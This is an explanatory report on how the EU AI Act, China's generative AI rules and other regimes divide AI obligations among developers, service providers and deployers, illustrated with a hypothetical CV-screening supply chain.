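# How jurisdictions divide AI obligations between developers, service providers and deployers

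## Who is in the AI supply chain, and what does a law decide when it names a duty-holder?

Laws on artificial intelligence place obligations on the organisations that build, sell or use it. One law may require tests before a model's release, and another may require a notice telling people that they are talking to a machine. Several companies are usually involved between the training of a model and its effect on a person, so the law also has to say who must meet each requirement. The person or company on whom a law places an obligation is called the duty-holder.

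Jurisdictions place AI duties on different parties. The European Union divides them between the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it. China's rules fall mainly on whoever offers a generative AI service to the public. California and New York have laws for the few companies that train the largest models. South Korea puts companies that build AI and companies that offer products with it in one legal category. The United Kingdom relies on its existing sector regulators.

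The problem is fairly new. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how machine learning began as in-house work, with one organisation, often one researcher, collecting the data, training the model and testing it. Developers first looked outside for data work, using public datasets such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They then learned to adapt models that others had trained, which costs far less than starting afresh, and after 2022 models like OpenAI's GPT made this a common way to build AI products. Hopkins and colleagues regard the division of labour as healthy because it lowers costs and lets firms specialise, but it also means that often nobody is in charge of the whole process.

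### From the training run to the person affected

The AI supply chain starts with chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and firms that collect and label data. A developer uses what they supply to train a model. Training automatically adjusts the model's millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training data well. The developer can then keep the model to itself, publish the weights for anyone to download, or sell access through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Other firms build products on the model, sometimes after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Hosts and resellers supply these products to organisations, which use them on people, for example to diagnose a patient or decide a loan application.

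In a hypothetical hiring case, Lab A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Firm B uses the model to build a product that reads CVs and scores candidates. B owns no servers, so Cloud C hosts the product. Reseller D imports it into another country and sells licences there. Employer E buys a licence, sets a minimum score for an interview, and uses the product to screen applicants for its vacancies. An applicant scores below the minimum and receives a rejection. Lab A's staff also use a newer, unreleased model in their own research.

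Real supply chains can have more links than this. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hiring tool that the employer sees as one product but that combines software that turns scanned pages into text, a second tool that extracts the relevant passages, and a model that predicts the candidate's quality.

Lab A sells a model, and Firm B sells a system built on it. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build it into many different products. A system is one such product, ready for use. Firm B supplies the upload form, the instructions to the model, the scoring scale and the screen where a recruiter reads the result. The same model may also be used in an app for children's stories and a coding assistant.

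The difference matters because some duties make sense at only one of the two levels. For example, a hiring tool can be checked for fairness to older applicants only once it exists. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that older, single-purpose AI was built for a specific task, so its builder knew what to test. A firm can fine-tune a general-purpose model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know that anyone is fine-tuning it, or why.

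### Which party, and which act

A legislature that writes an AI duty has to decide which party owes it and which act triggers it. The hiring case has a different outcome under each trigger.

If a law's trigger is training, Lab A owes the duty for both the model it sells and the one that only its own staff use, even before it has any customers. Firm B owes nothing unless its fine-tuning counts as training. If the trigger is putting AI on the market, Lab A owes the duty for the model it sells, Firm B for the CV tool, and Reseller D perhaps for importing it, but the law doesn't cover Lab A's unreleased model. If the trigger is offering AI to the public, the law would cover a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, but it may not cover Firm B's tool, which only employers can buy. If the trigger is use, Employer E owes the duty. Lab A may owe it too, as the user of its own unreleased model,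 if the law covers research use.

The duty-holder's name alone can therefore mislead. A statute may bind "developers" and still not apply to Lab A's unreleased model if the duty begins at sale.

Legislators usually narrow a law's coverage further, either by what people use the AI for or by the size of the model. Wang and colleagues are sceptical of using size. They argue that legislators who regulate models have little to go on except technical properties, such as the amount of computation used in training, and that these are poor proxies for the harms of particular applications. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This criticism seems right for the rejected applicant, whose problem comes from one use of the model, but less clearly right for a dangerous ability that is present in every product built on the model.

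Duties follow acts, so one company can hold several roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, supplies models to other firms and operates its own chatbot. If Employer E's IT department had built a screening tool on Lab A's model, Employer E would have had Firm B's role as well as its own. Roles can also change after a sale. *Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer) explains that, under the EU AI Act, an organisation moves from user to supplier if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system (one for a listed sensitive use such as hiring) or modifies it significantly.

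### What each party can see

Dividing the duties is hard because the parties don't all know what they need to know. Lab A knows how it trained the model and what its tests found, but it may not know that an employer in another country is using the model to reject applicants. Employer E knows the vacancy, the applicants and the cut-off score, but almost nothing about the training data. Firm B knows some of what Lab A knows and some of what Employer E knows.

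*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this difficulty the "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those firms deal with. Employer E knows Reseller D and has probably heard of Firm B, but it knows that Lab A's model does the reading only if someone has told it. The idea extends the older "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one in particular seems answerable for it. Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this problem in computer systems in 1996, when the people involved mostly worked for one organisation. Cobbe and colleagues add that they now often work for separate companies, each of which keeps control of its own part and runs it as a service for the others.

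The horizon matters most for laws that rely on risk assessment. Whoever assesses the CV tool has to know both how the developer built the model and where, and on whom, the employer uses it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many chains no single party knows enough about both, or has enough control over both. What a party does know can also become outdated, because Lab A may update the model after Firm B has finished testing. They suggest remedies such as "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, but expect these to let a party see only a step or two further along the chain. Their argument is based on how cloud services and their contracts work, not on a survey of how far real companies can see, and the actual distance to the horizon surely varies a lot.

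*Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before whatever the user types. According to the paper, each firm in a chain can add its own instructions but see only those, even though the additions may change the model's behaviour considerably. For example, Lab A might tell the model to avoid certain topics, Firm B to score CVs out of 100, and Employer E to prefer candidates who live nearby. The firm that runs the model can probably see all of these instructions, because the combined text has to reach its servers, but the paper's claim holds for the other firms.

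Some laws entitle people to demand explanations. Hopkins and colleagues found, in both formal analysis and experiments, that an explanation becomes less faithful as the chain gets longer and as more components feed into it. An applicant who asked Employer E for reasons might get an account that Firm B's tool had assembled from the outputs of other tools. Hopkins and colleagues' other case study concerned fairness. When a base model satisfied certain definitions of fairness, the firms that built on it faced a different trade-off between fairness and performance, even if they were using another definition. Firm B can thus inherit a constraint that it did not choose and may not know about. It also cannot easily take the finished product apart to find the cause, because AI components mix more like a blended soup than like Lego bricks, in the researchers' comparison.

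*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user. Firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A firm may also create a risk without realising it, or the risk may come from the combination of several firms' components and appear only once someone uses the product. A law can deal with confidentiality by ordering one firm to hand documents to another. Such an order does little when nobody knows about the risk yet, so somebody has to watch the product in use and report back up the supply chain.

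Developers disclose rather little when left to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored them on their openness, and the average was 40 out of 100. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls this a significant fall from the year before and lists training data among the subjects on which companies are opaque.

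### How layered and how concentrated real chains are

Models with downloadable weights leave a public record, which shows that some have several generations of descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public library of such models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

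About a third of the models on the site had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses and risks. The cards tended to get shorter from a parent model to the models derived from it. Licences also became more permissive, sometimes contrary to the original terms. A company in Lab A's position therefore cannot count on others passing on its warnings or licence conditions with the model.

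Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found in Hugging Face's download history a new layer of repackagers between developers and users, who convert and compress other people's models. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. Repackagers did not train the original models and do not use them to make decisions about people, so neither "developer" nor "deployer" fits them well. Those further down the supply chain are also getting less information about the models, as the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to under 40% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are only a rough proxy for use.

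Commercial ties in the AI supply chain are heavily concentrated. Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026, and mapped about 9,700 organisations. The best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of the ties between companies, and concentration has risen since late 2023 even as more firms joined. For ties that concern AI models, the 1,204 companies on the map were about as concentrated as a market of 28 firms with equal shares. The map over-represents large developers because the search started from 36 of them and ran in English. Cen and colleagues think that market shares by revenue, which the map doesn't measure, would probably look even more concentrated.

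Some companies get access to AI models indirectly. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. A big cloud company can also occupy several places in a single supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues sketch a chain in which the same firm hosts an AI service, sells a different AI service to another cloud provider, and hosts the finished application.

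At the other end are many companies like Employer E. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports official figures showing that around 20% of EU firms with ten or more staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) found that 53% of AI-using firms bought their AI ready-made in 2021, though cheap access to general-purpose models has probably changed that figure since. A duty on the developers of leading general-purpose models falls on perhaps a few dozen companies, while a duty on everyone who uses AI would fall on around a fifth of all EU businesses with ten or more staff, most of which have never examined how a model works internally.

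The main regimes have settled on the following duty-holders and triggers.

| Regime | Main duty-holder | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider of the model | Putting the model on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Putting the system on the market or into service under its own name |
| | Deployer | Using the system under its own authority |
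| China, generative AI rules | Service provider | Offering the service to the public in mainland China |
| California and New York, frontier laws | Frontier developer | Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations |
| US state consumer laws | Developer and deployer | Supplying or using AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or credit |
| United Kingdom | Whoever existing sector law binds | The regulated activity, with or without AI |
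| South Korea | AI business operator | Developing AI, or offering products or services that use it |
| Japan | Businesses that develop, supply or use AI | Doing so in the course of business |
| Data protection law | Controller, with narrower duties for the processor | Processing personal data |

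## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between providers and deployers?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI product on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the hiring case, Firm B is the provider of the CV tool, Employer E is its deployer, and Lab A is the provider of the general-purpose model that the tool is built on. Some of the Act's duties already apply, but those for high-risk systems such as the CV tool do not. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring.

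### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service "under its own name or trademark". A company that pays contractors to write its software is therefore still the provider, and so is one that gives its product away. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional.

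"Placing on the market" means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. Firm B does this when it first offers the CV tool to EU customers. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for the supplier's own use in the EU. This includes tools that are never sold, so an employer that builds a screening tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. For general-purpose models, the definition of provider mentions only placing on the market, so it may not cover a developer that keeps its model to itself.

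The definition of a deployer requires "authority" over the AI system. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation has this authority if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how people use it, even if it has no technical control. Employer E is therefore a deployer even though the tool runs on Cloud C's servers and Employer E cannot change the code. Its recruiters are not deployers in their own right, because they act on its instructions.

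Under the guidelines, for example, a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, an employer that handed all its recruitment to an agency and took no part in choosing the tools would probably not be one either. The guidelines are non-binding and deal only with transparency, but the Act has a single definition of deployer for all its duties.

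### The duties for high-risk systems

A provider whose system has a use on the Act's high-risk list may still conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but the provider must document that assessment. Firm B could hardly reach that conclusion, since the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

The provider's duties in the table come from Article 16. *Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and other parties*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives that article with the new dates. The deployer's duties come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* and from Article 27.

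| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Make the system meet the Act's requirements, carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the system | Employers: inform workers' representatives and affected workers. Public bodies: check that the system is registered, and register their own use |
| Organisation | Run a quality management system | Take measures to ensure that staff follow the provider's instructions |
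| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Data | Use training and test data of the required quality | Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them |
| Records | Keep the technical documentation, and any logs under its control | Keep any logs under its control for at least six months |
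| Problems | Correct the system and inform others | Monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately |
| People affected | Make the system accessible to people with disabilities | Tell people that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them |
| Fundamental rights | No separate assessment | Some deployers: assess the effects before first use |

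In a conformity assessment, a provider demonstrates that its system meets the requirements for risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Firm B would carry out the assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

Employer E's duties depend a good deal on the instructions Firm B has written. If the instructions require a recruiter to read every CV that the tool rejects, Employer E must arrange for that, though it can decide how to organise the work. When Employer E discovers a serious incident, it must inform Firm B first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 does not require it to inform Lab A, whose model may be the cause.

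Only some deployers have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. Article 27, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the amended Act, requires one from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them and what will happen if the harm occurs, and then send the results to the authority. A city council using the CV tool would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool would not.

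### How another company becomes the provider

Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on all the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The simplest case is rebranding. If Employer E put its own trademark on the CV tool and offered it to its franchisees, it would become the provider without changing any code. Firm B would also become a provider if it bought a finished screening tool from another vendor and sold it under its own name. The rule is "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the obligations differently, so Employer E could pay Firm B to keep doing the conformity work. It is unclear from the text how much such a contract would help Employer E against a regulator.

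A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or the purpose for which it was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), gives an example similar to Employer E. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

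Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist. Each could alter who gets an interview. Changing the cut-off through a setting the vendor supplies seems the safest, since the vendor must have foreseen that customers would use it, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

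Firm B must also consider whether replacing Lab A's model with a newer version is a substantial modification. If it is, Firm B remains the provider but needs a new conformity assessment. It can make this less likely by planning for such changes in its first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment, because its breadth also determines how easily a customer's later changes will fall outside it.

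The change-of-purpose rule applies to systems that were not already high-risk. Suppose Lab A sells a general-purpose chat assistant and Firm B uses it, through its API, to rank CVs. Firm B becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not technically altered the assistant. If Firm B instead builds on Lab A's bare model, it is a provider under the ordinary definition because it has developed a new system. Firm B's duties are the same either way, but Lab A's duties towards Firm B may differ.

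Employer E could cross this line without noticing. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. Its HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. University teachers might similarly use one to write model answers for marking exams. It isn't clear whether either use gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. If it does, a great many ordinary users would have to carry out conformity assessments, which few of them could do.

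The CERRE paper's main criticism is that the modification rules compare a system with an assessed original, and a general-purpose assistant has none. The comparison also works badly when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's tool to score patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's ward alarm uses the score to set its thresholds. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients could make the alarm less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm and neither product has undergone a substantial modification.

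CERRE's series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would gain from a narrow reading of "substantial". Schnurr recommends leaving routine updates outside the rule, which would suit them. But he also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together amounted to a large one, and the ambiguities he describes are clear from the text of the Act.

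### What the first provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider through one of these changes, the original provider is no longer responsible as provider for that specific system, but it must still cooperate with the new provider. The Omnibus added that this includes supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. If Employer E substantially modified the CV tool, Firm B would have to give Employer E all of these.

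An original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Lab A could put such a clause in the terms of its chat assistant, but Firm B can't sensibly use one for the CV tool, which is already high-risk.

A separate rule in Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Because this rule has no opt-out, Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses may still have to help a customer that builds its system into a high-risk product. The question matters more now that the Omnibus has made breaches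 of both rules punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Cooperation also depends on the original provider knowing about the modification. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to notify the provider, and a provider with many customers may not notice the change on its own.

The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). It released separate draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk on 19 May 2026, after missing an initial February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have released the value-chain guidelines.

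### The separate layer for general-purpose models

Lab A's duties as a model provider come from another part of the Act and apply regardless of how the model is used. Under the Commission's working test, described in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video.

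Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The provider must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through products built on them. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

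The Act defines a deployer as the user of an AI system, so there are no deployers at the model level. Neither Employer E nor Firm B has duties under Articles 53 and 55, though Firm B would if it changed the model enough to become a model provider itself.

These duties are already in force, unlike those for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

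### When fine-tuning makes a new model provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as having developed a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains the indicative test, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations that went into training the original.

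Suppose Lab A trained a model with 200 billion weights on 25 trillion tokens (word fragments). Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total is 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. Firm B fine-tunes the whole model on one billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements, which takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 1.2 × 10^21 operations, about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, Firm B would need to train on more than 8 trillion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

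If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, fixed thresholds apply. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. Firm B is well below both. A modification of Lab A's model using 5 × 10^24 operations would exceed the fixed threshold but not the one based on Lab A's figure. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

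CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a modifier that crosses the threshold has obligations only for its modification, so it might add details of its new training data to the existing documentation. The threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, however much computing it uses.

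The computing power used to modify a model is an unreliable measure of how much its behavior changes. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests using far less than a third of the computing power of the original training. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission might still treat such a change as significant, but a firm that relied on the figure would assume it had no obligations as a model provider. The figure also doesn't affect Article 25, under which Firm B is the provider of a high-risk hiring tool regardless of how much it fine-tunes the model, if at all.

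### Who tells people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 sets transparency duties for many systems outside the high-risk list. In general, providers must supply information that can be built into the product, while deployers must supply information when only they know it is needed.

If a system interacts with people, the provider must design it so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must also ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark. The deployer must inform people when it uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. It must also disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

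If Firm B added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, Firm B would have to build in a notice telling applicants they were talking to a machine. If Employer E made a recruitment video with a synthetic version of a celebrity, the maker of the video generator would have to add the hidden mark, and Employer E would have to add the visible label. A company that built its own generator and published such a video would have to add both.

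Under the July 2026 guidelines, a person who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer and does not have to label it, although the provider of the tool must still mark the file. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either. The Commission encourages them to preserve the marks and labels, but the Act does not require it.

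These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes one exception for providers of systems already on the market by then, who had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because the technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Until then, the rejected applicant has to rely on other law, such as data protection and equality law.

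The delay may last longer for some products. If Firm B lawfully sells its first copy of the CV tool in the EU before the new date, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Firm B therefore has a reason to launch early and perhaps to put off improvements.

The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies to both providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient knowledge of it. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators made the change because of the burden on small firms.

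The change in supervision matters most to large developers. The AI Office now has exclusive power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in its corporate group, developed. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. If Lab A sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool. Firm B's tool, built on the same model, would come under a national authority. Employer E would answer to a national authority whichever tool it bought, because the AI Office's power covers deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

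Exceptions apply to AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also gained exclusive power over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the model.

One addition to the Act's list of banned practices divides responsibility between providers and deployers differently. It covers AI that generates sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make such images, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system that lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image generator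 for ordinary work does not break the ban, but the company that supplied the generator may.

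## Whom do China's generative AI rules bind, and with what duties?

China's main rules on generative AI bind whoever offers a service to the public. They have no equivalent of the EU's deployer, and they mostly apply to a developer only when it also offers a service. Employer E has no duties under them, and Firm B probably has none for the CV tool. If Firm B also runs a careers chatbot that any jobseeker in China can use, and the chatbot sends each question to Lab A's model through a programming interface, the rules clearly bind Firm B and may also bind Lab A.

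China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write separate rules for each technology or use as it begins to concern them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of these rules. The instruments differ considerably in legal force.

| Instrument | In effect from | Status | Main addressees |
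|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | January 2023 | Binding | Service providers, technical supporters, users |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Service providers |
| Labelling Measures | September 2025 | Binding | Service providers and content platforms |
| Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | January 2026 | Statute, without detailed duties for companies | The state |
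| AI Ethics Review Measures | Spring 2026 | Binding, on a trial basis | Organisations that research and develop AI |
| Human-like interaction measures | 15 July 2026 | Binding | Service providers and app stores |
| Supreme People's Court Opinion | September 2026 | Guidance to courts on existing law | Courts |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Non-binding | AI companies generally |

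### Three roles in the Deep Synthesis Provisions

The Deep Synthesis Provisions date from November 2022 and cover AI that generates or substantially alters text, images, audio or video. The immediate concern was deepfakes and cloned voices. Legal 500 explains that the provisions divide duties among service providers, technical supporters and users. The service provider offers the tool, the technical supporter supplies its underlying technology, and the user makes or spreads content with the tool.

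The service provider has most of the duties. It must check users' real identities, control content and label synthetic material. The technical supporter shares the provider's duties to manage training data and review the algorithms. Users must not make illegal content or remove the labels. If Lab A licensed a talking-face model to Firm B for use in the careers chatbot, Lab A would be the technical supporter and Firm B the service provider. A jobseeker who used the model to make a video CV would be the user.

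### One duty-holder in the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) dropped the separate role of technical supporter. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programming interface. A company that supplies only the technology can therefore be a provider. Because the Deep Synthesis Provisions remain in force, Lab A might be a technical supporter under those provisions and a provider under the Interim Measures, for the same model and the same customer.

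Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public, including developers that keep their models in-house.

The Measures don't define "the public", but they don't cover Employer E, which only uses AI in its own hiring. It is less clear whether they cover Firm B's CV tool. Its customers are employers, who might count as the public, but The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* took products for enterprises to be exempt. Whether the Measures cover Lab A may depend on how it sells access. If any software developer can sign up online, it is hard to argue that the interface is not open to the public. If Lab A instead negotiates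 contracts with a few firms, it fits the definition of a provider in Article 22 but may fall outside the scope in Article 2.

The draft that the CAC published for comment in April 2023 had a wider scope. It covered research and development and did not exempt organisations that did not offer the technology to the public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) wrote in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* that narrowing the scope greatly reduced the burden at the development stage and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own work. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, whom Teng (2023) quotes, said that many of the strictest controls were giving way to the promotion of the AI industry.

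The regulators also softened several duties:

- The draft told providers to "ensure" that training data were authentic, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text asks for effective measures to improve them.
- A requirement that generated content be true and accurate became a duty to take measures to improve its accuracy and reliability.
- Providers no longer have three months to retrain a model so that it stops producing a given kind of illegal content. Retraining remains one of the remedies, with no deadline.
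- A duty to check users' real identities disappeared. Duan and colleagues suggest that many services supplied through programming interfaces could not have carried out such checks, though other internet rules may still require them.

### What a provider must do

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content. This is a heavier role than a host's, because the law treats the chatbot's output as the provider's own. If the service involves personal information, the provider also has the duties of a personal information processor, the Chinese term for roughly what European law calls a controller. The provider must also sign a service agreement with registered users.

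A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities (Article 14). It must also warn users who break the law with the service, limit the functions available to them or cut them off. Article 4 bans content such as violence, obscenity, false information and incitement to subvert state power.

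Several duties concern training, but they still fall on the service provider. Under Article 7, the provider must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. When regulators inspect the service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain the source, scale and type of the training data, the labelling rules, and how the algorithm works.

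A company that trained its own model can do all this. Firm B can't retrain Lab A's model and may know little about its training data. It can filter answers, block certain questions, or complain to Lab A, but anything more depends on its contract with Lab A. If both companies count as providers, each is responsible under Article 9 for the same answer to the same jobseeker, and the Measures contain no rule for dividing that responsibility. The China Project listed this split between upstream and downstream companies among the "known unknowns" in July 2023. Later rules have not settled it in general terms.

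Article 20 covers services supplied from abroad. If one breaks the Measures, the CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Duan and colleagues write that a domestic company that embeds a foreign service in its own public product must itself comply, and that regulators can punish it if it does not. So if Lab A were American, Firm B would be the company the authorities could punish.

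The Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. Where those laws contain no applicable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Filing a model and registering a product

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These are services that could shape what many people think or do. A chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject clearly qualifies, but the provider of a public tool that only removes the background from photographs could reasonably argue that it doesn't. The April 2023 draft would have required the security assessment for every service offered to the public.

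The Measures don't distinguish a company that trained a model from one that calls another company's model, but regulators do in practice, using two procedures alongside the algorithm filing.

*Filing* applies to a company that offers the public its own model. The company submits a safety assessment covering the training data, the model's answers to test questions and the service's safeguards. The provincial office of the CAC examines the application first, then the national office does. Filing works much like a licence because the company must complete it before launch.

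*Registration* is for products that directly call a model that has already completed filing. The provincial office handles it, and it requires less paperwork because the regulator has already examined the model. The product must show users which filed model it relies on.

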